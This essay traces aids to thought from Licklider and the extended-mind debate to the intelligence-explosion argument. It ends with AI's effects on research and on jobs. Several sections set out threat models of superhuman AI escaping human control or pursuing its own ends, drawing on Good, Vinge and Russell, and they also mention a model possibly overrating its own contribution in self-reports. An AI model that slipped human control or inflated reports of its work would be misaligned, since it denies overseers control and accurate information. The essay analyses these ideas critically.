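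In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching for information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had plotted a graph, he could often see the answer immediately. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he therefore proposed that people set the goals, suggest hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work in between. He acknowledged that he had studied only himself, but a researcher today would probably recognise the description.

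Licklider did not expect this division to last. He thought machines might in due course outdo the human brain in most of the functions people considered its own, and that the partnership might last ten years or five hundred. He was one of the founders of the idea that computers should help people think, and he saw no contradiction between that idea and his expectation that computers would eventually work without them.

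In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought a tool should be studied as part of a system that also includes the person, the language and methods the person uses, other artifacts, and the training needed to use them all. A change to any part can change what the rest can do. To show this, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried writing with it, which was slow and clumsy. If every pencil had weighed that much, he argued, people with the same brains would have written much less and would have developed other ways of keeping records and doing arithmetic.

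Engelbart's group built a computer system for writing, linking and sharing documents. In a public demonstration in 1968, Engelbart showed the mouse, links between documents, and editing shared with a colleague in another building. The group used the system for its own work, including improving the system itself. This was a kind of feedback loop, in which better tools for thinking helped people build still better ones. People supplied the ideas on every round, as they had with Maudslay's lathe.

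### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the boldest claim for continuity, that some aids to thought are literally parts of their users' minds. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, wants to see it too. He looks up the address in his notebook and sets off. We naturally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should also say Otto believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook plays the part in his life that memory plays in hers.

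Their general rule became known as the parity principle. Something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking inside the head. They did not want to include every book in the library, so they listed what sets the notebook apart. Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it says without a second thought. They were less sure whether he must also have consciously accepted its contents at some point.

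Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that this confuses what thinking depends on with what thinking is. Otto's thinking depends on his notebook, but it also depends on food, which is not part of his thinking. They add that ink on paper means something only because people agree on what it means, while thoughts have meaning without any such agreement. Robert Rupert objects that human memory and notebooks behave too differently to belong to one kind, since memories fade, blend together and interfere with one another and notebook entries do not. Supporters can reply that Inga and Otto both get to the museum for the same sort of reason, and that scientists who study behaviour need a word for what they share. Both sides are describing the same facts, so the dispute is largely about which similarities should determine what we call "mind".

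Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind can still matter in practice. If it is, destroying it is closer to injuring him than to damaging his property. The question matters less for whether AI breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. Either way, the notebook has been good for Otto because he decides what goes into it, he can read every word, and it never rewrites itself.

Clark applies the idea to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he argues that building hybrid thinking systems out of brains and other resources is "our basic nature". On this view, it is a mistake to ask what AI will do to the unaided human mind, since people have not relied on unaided minds for a very long time. He points out that human Go players began to try more novel moves after programs had surpassed them, so a stronger machine need not make its users more passive. He still wants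 people to become better at deciding what to trust. According to New Scientist, he also worries that relying on online services makes people vulnerable, because those services may become unavailable.

An AI service does not fit the original conditions well. Otto wrote his own entries and knows where they came from, whereas a language model produces sentences that its user has never seen, let alone accepted. The company can also change the model overnight. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate concept for this case, between what a person intends and what a tool extends. When a writer accepts a suggested sentence and continues from it, the suggestion helps shape what the writer goes on to mean. The paper likens this more to thinking alongside another person than to consulting a notebook, and lists creative atrophy and alienation among the risks. The comparison with another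 person seems to describe writing with a language model better than Otto's notebook does, though good editors have always shaped what writers go on to mean in the same way.

### What calculators did to school mathematics

Pocket calculators gave researchers a way to test Thamus's prediction. When cheap calculators reached schools in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would stop learning arithmetic. Researchers compared classes that used calculators with classes that did not, and in 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 reports of such comparisons.

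Students who could use calculators in the test scored much higher, as expected, since the machine did the arithmetic. Thamus's prediction concerns how students did afterwards with only pencil and paper. In every grade but one, average students who had used calculators alongside ordinary lessons did at least as well on paper as students who had not used them, and they liked mathematics more. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. A plausible reason is that children of that age are still learning the methods that the calculator replaces.

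In 2003, Aimee Ellington combined the results of 54 later studies of calculator use. Students' skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had hindered students' mathematical skills.

These findings count against the general fear that people's minds will deteriorate if machines do their mental tasks. But in the typical study, teachers still taught arithmetic by hand, and many of the trials lasted only weeks or months. The studies show that adding calculators to lessons does little harm, but they cannot show what would happen if calculators replaced the lessons. Most students no longer learn to extract square roots on paper or use logarithm tables, though few people think this was a mistake.

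### Whether AI belongs in this series

Suppose a bakery sells 1,677 loaves a day and the owner wants to know how many that makes in a year. If she multiplies by 365, her calculator gives 612,105. But if the bakery closes on all 52 Sundays, she has to know to multiply by 313 instead, which gives 524,901. Every aid from the clay tablet to the pocket calculator stored information or carried out steps that somebody had specified, while people chose the problem and judged the answer. These aids therefore met the conditions about aims and checking nearly as well as spectacles do. The exception is Ashby's amplifier, which in 1956 was mostly a proposal.

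Some recent authors think that AI belongs in the same series. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, compare it with writing, which stored thoughts outside the head, and with printing, which made copying them cheap. They put the comparison into a formula for the output of mental work:

output = A × C^α × K^β × E^γ

Here C is a person's mental capacity, K is the knowledge available, E is effort and A is a constant for everything else. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. Writing and printing increased K, whereas AI multiplies C and E. If all three exponents were one third, an AI system that doubled both capacity and effort would raise output by 59%.

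The formula assumes much of what it seems to show. It multiplies everything else by human capacity and effort, so output is zero if no person contributes anything, and AI can only work through people. Fang and colleagues offer a second formula, which adds up separate tasks and counts each one as the work of either a person or an AI system, so a person adds nothing to a task that the AI system does. The first formula describes enhancement and the second describes replacement, and we cannot tell from the mathematics which better describes a given job. Fang and colleagues themselves note that writing is static storage, while AI can generate new content.

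In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) treat that difference as more serious. They accept that people have predicted mental decline from every powerful aid to thought since the *Phaedrus*, and that this record should make us slower to believe the next prediction. (We may also remember the *Phaedrus* partly because its prediction looks wrong.) But they argue that earlier aids left human reasoning intact, whereas AI agents are the first to offer a substitute for "the inferential step itself".

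A calculator replaces inferences, if arithmetic counts as inference, and Leibniz wanted symbols to replace many more. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist even chose its own steps, and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. It worked only from axioms and rules its makers gave it, and anybody who knew the rules could check its proofs line by line. Current systems choose steps in many more subjects, including law, medicine and business, where nobody has written down all the rules and where an expert may take longer to check an answer than the system took to produce it.

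Kallel and El Louadi also consider who besides the user benefits from an aid to thought. Written and printed answers usually stay where other people can find them, but an answer in a private chat may help only the person who asked. They report that in the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. The programmers may simply have moved their reasoning somewhere less visible. Some AI systems, however, add a great deal to public knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins.

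Much depends on which part of the work people hand over. Tankelevitch (2025) observes that generative AI commonly replaces activities through which people think, such as writing and research. Someone who drafts a difficult letter often works out what she wants to say while writing it, and she skips that step if a machine writes the letter for her. Sarkar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, treats this as a design choice and wants systems that challenge their users instead of obeying them. Such a system would be closer to Licklider's partner than to Ashby's amplifier, but it would require more effort from its users, who may prefer to have the work done for them.

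If the bakery's owner gives her whole question to an AI system, she may well get a better answer than the calculator's, because the system can ask whether the bakery closes on Sundays. But it can also assume that the bakery never closes and give her the wrong figure, 612,105, in a well-written paragraph. She can catch the mistake only if she thinks to ask how many days the system counted.

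## Whether intelligence differs because it makes all other tools

Some people think enhanced intelligence differs in kind from enhanced strength or sight because people use intelligence to invent all their other tools, including the lever, the steam engine and the lens. A better lens improves only sight, but better intelligence should improve every later invention, including lenses. If a machine supplies the intelligence, it could also design a more intelligent machine, which could design a better one still, without a person taking part.

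Many old tools made people better at making tools. Reading glasses let instrument makers keep working after fifty, and engineers used paper and logarithm tables to design engines. Nobody thinks glasses or logarithms broke the pattern, so improving the toolmaker cannot be enough to break it. The new element is a machine that designs its own successor, because it would remove one of the four conditions on which the benefits of older tools may have depended.

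### Good's last invention

The statistician I. J. Good (1959) remarked in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that people had devised tools that aid thought, or to some extent replace it, for more than two thousand years. His examples included Aristotle's logic and George Boole's "Laws of Thought". Good (1962) described where such tools might lead, starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that, at many times the expense, engineers could probably build one with the intelligence of a human baby, and for slightly more they could match the baby Isaac Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

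Later writers usually quote Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good argued that this machine could design better ones and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

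Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine soon, but he was unsure it would be a benefit. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100,000 million to the world and valued the machine at a million times that, but added that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant.

His word "unquestionably" is too strong. An ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine by definition, but the definition does not settle how much better. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the next 2.5% better, and so on. Every machine improves on the one before, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion happens only if the gains do not shrink too fast, which depends on how hard the research becomes.

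### Enhancing people instead

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because he believed people's existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it. He also argued that Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person as one.

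If Vinge is right about this, Brey's Extension Thesis no longer covers the machine, because a machine that pursued only its own ends would not be a means of carrying out anyone's intentions.

Vinge saw four routes to the singularity. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, and so might large networks together with their users. People might also become superhumanly intelligent through close links with computers or through biology. He called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and expected it to be much easier than building an intelligent machine from nothing, because humans have already solved the hardest development problems. He thought that even in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

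Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building a machine intelligence from scratch. After reviewing his proposals, he could say only that they might give people more options. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has made human beings treat competition as deadly, so a machine might turn out kinder than an amplified person. Enhancing people does keep human beings in charge of the aims, but that does not make it safe, because human beings also chose how to use the Maxim gun.

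Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Organisers later did, and in 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online event against teams that included grandmasters. They won largely because they were good at deciding which program to consult and when. Chess programs have since improved so much that even a very good player can now hardly improve on the program's move. For a few years, a person and a machine together were stronger than either alone, which is enhancement in Brey's sense. Enhancement then became replacement, although a person could still take part in the game.

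### Gorillas, chimpanzees and calculators

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares people who build superhuman machines with the ancestors of the gorilla. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019) that Emmons quotes, he notes that about ten million years ago these ancestors accidentally created the line that led to humans, and asks how the gorillas feel about it now. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do with their forests. Russell uses the comparison to ask whether people could keep control of their future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

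A machine would not have to be better than people at everything to have the sort of advantage over them that people have over chimpanzees. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, uses chimpanzees to answer the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by the same reasoning people would not be smarter than chimpanzees. He observes that this reasoning would not help the chimpanzees, which survive only because people let them.

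Russell also lists some arguments that he thinks hardly deserve an answer. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none will. He is right that neither shows much about superhuman AI, but the calculator is a useful contrast to it because a calculator surpasses people only at arithmetic.

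The gorilla comparison has its own weakness, because the gorilla's ancestors did not choose to create human beings and could not test them, train them or decline to produce more of them. AI companies do all of these things, although it is unclear how well they control the results. The comparison shows that a less intelligent species can end up at the mercy of a more intelligent one, but gives little idea of how likely this is when the less intelligent species designs the other.

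### Power through tools

Intelligence was also not enough to give people power over gorillas. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time people posed little threat to gorillas as a species. The danger came mostly in the last two centuries, through tools such as guns, roads, mines and chainsaws, while human brains changed little.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this the centre of their reply to the gorilla comparison, in a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal technology", meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, not that its effects will be small. They say that intelligence is poorly defined, especially between species, and that people should ask instead about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today differ little in biology from their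 distant ancestors but have vastly more power because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, they say, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, and AI is another tool that adds to human power.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using things such as technology. On either account, we cannot infer how powerful something will be from how intelligent it is.

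A rifle would not make a gorilla much more powerful, because the gorilla could not aim it well, clean it or make more ammunition. Tools explain why modern people are more powerful than ancient ones, but not why people rather than gorillas accumulated tools. If AI systems could invent and use tools as people do, they would have the ability that let human power grow, whether or not we call it intelligence.

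Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep improving, but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. One of their reasons is that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with AI. This is trivially true if it only means that a person can match the machine by accepting whatever it proposes, which is roughly what a sensible chess player now does. But someone who approves every proposal without being able to judge it is the decision-maker only in name, because they cannot check the result. To show that people will keep real control, Narayanan and Kapoor need the stronger claim that people working with AI will usually have something to add.

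### Chollet and the baby Newton

In 2017 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In his summary of the argument, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that intelligence depends on its situation, because a brain works as part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also says that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence, and that most of that intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilization.

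On this view, Good's baby Newton needs more than a good brain. If he had been born 20,000 years ago, he might have become an excellent hunter, but he would not have discovered the law of gravity, because he would have had no algebra to learn, no paper to write on and no planetary tables to explain. A brilliant machine with nobody to learn from and no laboratory would be limited in the same way.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* in 2017. Chollet had mocked people who treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners "almost supernatural capabilities to shape their environment". MIRI answered that this describes well how a chimpanzee would see a human, and that the civilization of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517.

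The comparison with 1517 helps Chollet at least as much as MIRI. People in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, so the "magic" came from five centuries of accumulated knowledge. The chimpanzee is the better example for MIRI. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, with their baby son, and treated the two as alike as they could. Gua learned some things faster than the boy, but after nine months she had not learned to speak a word. She lacked whatever it takes to absorb the civilization she was living in.

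Unlike Gua and the prehistoric Newton, large language models start with much of the intelligence that Chollet locates outside the brain, because developers train them on a great part of what people have written. Chollet's argument therefore does not show that AI systems must build their own civilization before they can do anything remarkable. It is stronger as an argument that they cannot learn everything from reading. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what organisations know is not written down, and that new knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, whose speed societies will limit.

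They compare two systems that learned from their own experience. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any human in a matter of hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by collecting data as they drive, but that process took more than twenty years because a mistake on the road can kill somebody. MIRI cites the rapid progress of Go programs to show that machine ability can jump even when no machine redesigns itself. That is true for games, which a computer can simulate perfectly. How far it applies to inventing ovens, medicines or new AI systems depends on how much of the work a computer can do without waiting for results from the physical world.

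### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view easier to test by making predictions about two specific tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human performance at both tasks is already close to the best possible, because the outcomes depend partly on chance.

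The effect of chance on forecasting is easy to calculate. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, while someone who says 60% averages 0.22. Even a perfect machine would barely beat this ordinary forecaster, and it would take a great many questions to tell them apart.

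But the limit that chance sets on forecasting depends on how much information and understanding the forecaster has. The UK Met Office says its four-day weather forecasts are now as accurate as its one-day forecasts were thirty years ago, because it has better observations and computers. Somebody in the 1990s could easily have mistaken ignorance about the weather for irreducible chance. Elections may be different, since voters sometimes do not know what they will do, but nobody has shown that human forecasters are near the limit.

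Tournaments on Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, give some evidence. In a summer 2025 contest, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants, many of them practised amateurs. But in a separate series, Metaculus's teams of professional forecasters were still clearly ahead of the AI systems in the second quarter of 2025. These results were consistent with the prediction, which was about trained people and particularly teams, though the margin for error looked small and AI systems have improved a good deal since.

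There is more evidence against the prediction about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Giving to charity is not clearly against a person's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point before the new result appeared, when they discounted an earlier experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. The new result therefore doesn't contradict their prediction as they wrote it, but it weakens their reason for it. If skilled people were already close to the limit of persuasion, nothing should be almost three times as effective as professionals. A direct test would have to measure whether AI can talk people into giving away their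 savings or passwords. No ethics committee would approve that test in that form, so the first good evidence may come from fraud cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan were still defending the view that AI is a normal technology in May 2026, when they replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them that AI's economic effects will be slow, but thinks its dangers are unlike those of earlier technologies because even developers do not know in advance what their systems will be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI can be misused, and that slow adoption gives no protection against this, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They think the important question is whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They want governments to strengthen defences throughout society,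 and think that attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands will fail because rivals can match the leading systems within months.

A day later, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined a case of AI making a tool. Google had said that a team of its AI agents built a whole operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had not published it or the resulting code. Google also had not reported checking whether the agents copied existing programs, although students often write small operating systems and many are online. It is therefore unclear how much of the design came from the agents rather than from the people who wrote the prompt. Kapoor and his colleagues still thought the case added to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

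### When capability feeds research

A program does not improve itself by writing an operating system. Good's idea is closer to research feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A simple model shows when this feedback makes progress accelerate.

Let A be the capability of AI systems, measured by how much research they can do in a month, and let K be all the research done so far. Suppose that every doubling of K produces r doublings of A, so that A is proportional to K^r.

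To double A, somebody has to multiply K by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. But the systems are now twice as capable, and if they supply all the research, they do it twice as fast. So

length of each doubling = length of the previous one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1, each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, but the systems doing it work twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.2, the research needed grows by a factor of only 1.78. Dividing that by 2 for the doubled speed gives 0.89, so each doubling is about 11% shorter than the last. If r is 0.7, the research needed grows by a factor of 2.69, and each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. The table shows the length of each doubling if the first takes a year.

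| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 16.2 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 10.7 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings would make the systems about a thousand times as capable. Raising r from 0.7 to 1.2 would cut the time this takes from most of a working life to a little over six years.

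When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula eventually gives physically impossible results. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. The formula must therefore stop applying at some point, though it could hold for long enough to matter. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy explains why that need not be an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially without suddenly making its owner rich.

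Vinge described in words what a low r would look like. If engineers could not automate design work as it grew more complex, improvements in hardware would level off. People would have some very powerful machines but could not improve them further. He thought this would probably look like both a golden age and an end of progress.

### Harder ideas and a missing loop

The hypothesis of runaway machine intelligence has had serious defenders. The philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against it, lists David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom, Good and Russell among them. A natural objection is that ideas become harder to find as a field advances, because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

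Computer chips are a well-known example. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that sustaining this rate took 18 times as much research by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

This result points toward an explosion, although it sounds like strong evidence against one. An 18-fold increase is a little over 4 doublings of research, and in the same 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Assuming that yearly research and total research grew at the same rate, which is good enough for a rough figure, r is roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1. Ideas can become much harder to find while each doubling of research still yields several doublings of the result.

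Chip progress did not become explosive because a chip with twice as many transistors did not do twice as much research. Engineers used computers to design new chips, but people still supplied most of the ideas, and the number of engineers grew slowly. The same was true of the machine tools that helped to make better machine tools. A high value of r leads to explosive progress only when the product can also do the research, as AI might.

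Nobody knows the value of r for AI. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in the field, published estimates for several kinds of software, some above 1 and some below. A doubling of capability is also hard to define. A system that answers twice as many test questions is not necessarily twice as good at research.

The model also assumes that doubling the effort doubles the research. Often it does not, because large groups duplicate work and spend more time coordinating. If doubling the effort multiplies useful research by only 1.62, then at r = 1.2 each doubling of capability takes 1.78 ÷ 1.62, or about 1.1, times as long as the one before, and progress slows down instead of speeding up. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI research is prone to such diminishing returns. The number of papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers have tended to crowd around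 popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades before these became the basis of nearly everything in the field.

### Waiting for computers and experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Finding out whether a new training idea helps may take thousands of chips running for weeks, and AI systems that think faster do not by themselves shorten that time.

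Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six for reading, planning and programming and four for running experiments. If AI systems do the first part ten times as fast, that part takes about four days. The whole project still takes 4.6 weeks, so research is only 2.2 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, research would be only 2.5 times as fast.

The feedback model can include the same limit. Suppose the speed of research depends equally on the capability of the systems and on the computing power available for experiments, so that doubling one without the other multiplies the speed by only the square root of 2, or about 1.41. With computing power fixed and r = 1.2, each doubling of capability takes 1.78 ÷ 1.41, or about 1.26 times as long as the last. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates only if r is more than 2. The threshold would return to 1 if computing power doubled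 together with capability, but doubling computing power requires more chips, factories and power stations, which take time to build.

Better researchers can get around some of this. They may choose experiments more wisely, learn more from small ones, or find ways to run large ones with less computing power. Nobody has measured how much these methods could help. The model can produce an explosion or a slowdown depending on how much experiments are assumed to matter, so the evidence has to come from what AI systems have done for AI research.

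### What AI has done for AI research so far

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two small case studies that provide some of the most useful independent evidence. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, and the outcome was similar.

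Bush's distinction between carrying out a procedure and choosing it fits these results fairly well. The agents could build and run what the research needed, but they did not produce research that experts in those questions would accept. But two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. The results also date from July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

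The companies have much more data, but they are reporting on themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. By its estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. A model might rate its own contribution too generously, and outsiders cannot easily check the ratings. The company has a commercial reason to show that its models are good at research, but also some reason not to alarm regulators.

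Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is also self-reported, but it is more believable because it makes the product look less impressive. Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He reads the results for OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems are already speeding up their own development.

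Anthropic's two findings are compatible. If Claude led 26% of the work and did that part instantly, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, and research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people have to supervise what Claude does, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. To double the speed of research this way, AI systems would have to do at least half of the work instantly. Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months and could reach half quite soon, so the lack of a twofold acceleration by September 2026 is weak evidence about the following year. It is also weak evidence about whether the work still left to people, such as choosing which questions are worth asking, will be as easy to hand over as the programming was.

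## What happens to human work when machines supply thinking

Before any company sold computers, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about what thinking machines would do to jobs. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no labourer with a pick and shovel could live on pay low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected the next one to devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

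Machines that supplied strength made thinking more valuable. The steam shovel put most diggers out of work, but it needed a driver, a mechanic and somebody to plan the job, and these people earned more than the diggers had. People whose physical labor was no longer needed could often learn other work. If machines supply thinking as well, they may already do any work these people could retrain for. Older tools were beneficial partly because each covered only some human capacities, and that would no longer be true with AI.

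A Language Log post, *AI panics*, quotes Wiener's 1950 guess that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to come into their own, and would then cause so much unemployment that the depression of the 1930s would seem "a pleasant joke". He had already warned one or two senior American union officials, who listened sympathetically but felt that their unions were not equipped to deal with the problem. His timing was badly wrong, and nothing like the unemployment he predicted followed.

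*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* blames Wiener's mistaken forecast of unemployment on his economics. It borrows an example in which a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, some workers move to buns, and the same 30 units make 15 of each. Nobody is out of work and everybody eats more. But a reader of that post objected that machines had so far devalued mostly physical labour, so Wiener's claim about mental labour was still untested. The reader has a point, because the example works only if people are still the cheapest way to make buns. Wiener's date depended on how soon machines would do ordinary mental work, and he underestimated how hard it is to build a machine that recognises patterns or controls a robot. That mistake is separate from his argument about what would happen once machines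 could do such work.

### How automation changes what work earns

Economists call a machine a complement to someone's work if it makes that work more valuable, and a substitute if it does the work instead. The steam shovel was a substitute for the diggers and a complement to its driver. A machine can replace a capacity, in Brey's sense, and still be a complement to the worker. A calculator, for example, replaces an engineer's arithmetic but is a complement to the engineer when it makes an hour of their time worth more.

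Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. It also makes production cheaper, and the extra output raises demand for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

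Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, and an equal part of the product's value always goes to each task. The workers' share of the income then equals the share of the tasks they do.

| | Tasks people do | Value of output | Paid to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 8 of 10 | $1,000 | $800 |
| Machines take two tasks, small productivity gain | 6 of 10 | $1,100 | $660 |
| Machines take two tasks, large productivity gain | 6 of 10 | $1,500 | $900 |
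| Small gain, then a new task for people replaces an old machine task | 7 of 10 | $1,200 | $840 |

After machines take over two tasks, output has to rise by a third before workers together earn $800 again. Automation therefore hurts workers most when the machine is only slightly better than they are. A self-service checkout that saves a shop almost no money displaces as many cashiers as one that saves a lot, and it adds almost nothing to demand for anyone else's work.

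New tasks have mattered a great deal. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. They also estimate that automation displaced workers faster, and new tasks appeared more slowly, in the three decades before 2019 than in earlier decades. They infer this largely from falls in the workers' share of an industry's income that price changes cannot explain, so anything else that cut the share, such as weaker unions, could look like automation. But they found that their estimates matched separate measures of automation and new tasks.

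In this model, new tasks won't necessarily go to people. When machines took over spinning and harvesting, the new jobs were for clerks, machinists and engineers, and people got them because no machine could do them. If an AI system can do a new task as soon as somebody thinks of it, the outcome in the last row of the table won't occur.

### The horse

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human workers would lose their importance in production, much as horses had after the tractor arrived.

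For most of the nineteenth century, better machines meant more work for horses. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses hauled them to and from the stations. The United States had about six times as many horses and mules in 1900 as in 1840, which was good evidence at the time that machines create work for horses. Its farms still had about 25 million in 1920, but cars, lorries and tractors then replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

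The cost of a working horse's feed and stable is a kind of living wage. Around 1915, American farmers used about a quarter of their cropland to feed horses and mules. When a tractor could do the work for less than the cost of keeping a horse, farmers stopped breeding replacements, even though horses could pull ploughs as well as before.

People differ from horses in ways that should make a similar decline less likely. Unlike horses, many people own houses, pensions or shares in the companies that use the machines. This protection is very uneven, since the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households own. People can also vote for taxes and benefits. As customers, they sometimes prefer human work for its own sake. For example, they still pay to watch human chess players, even though a phone can play better chess.

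In the past, the biggest difference between workers and horses was that workers could adapt. A horse could do little besides pull and carry, while a farm worker could learn to run a loom or keep accounts. Adaptability helps people only while there is a job they can learn that a machine cannot do more cheaply. AI threatens this advantage more directly than it threatens people's ownership of property or their right to vote.

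### What comparative advantage guarantees

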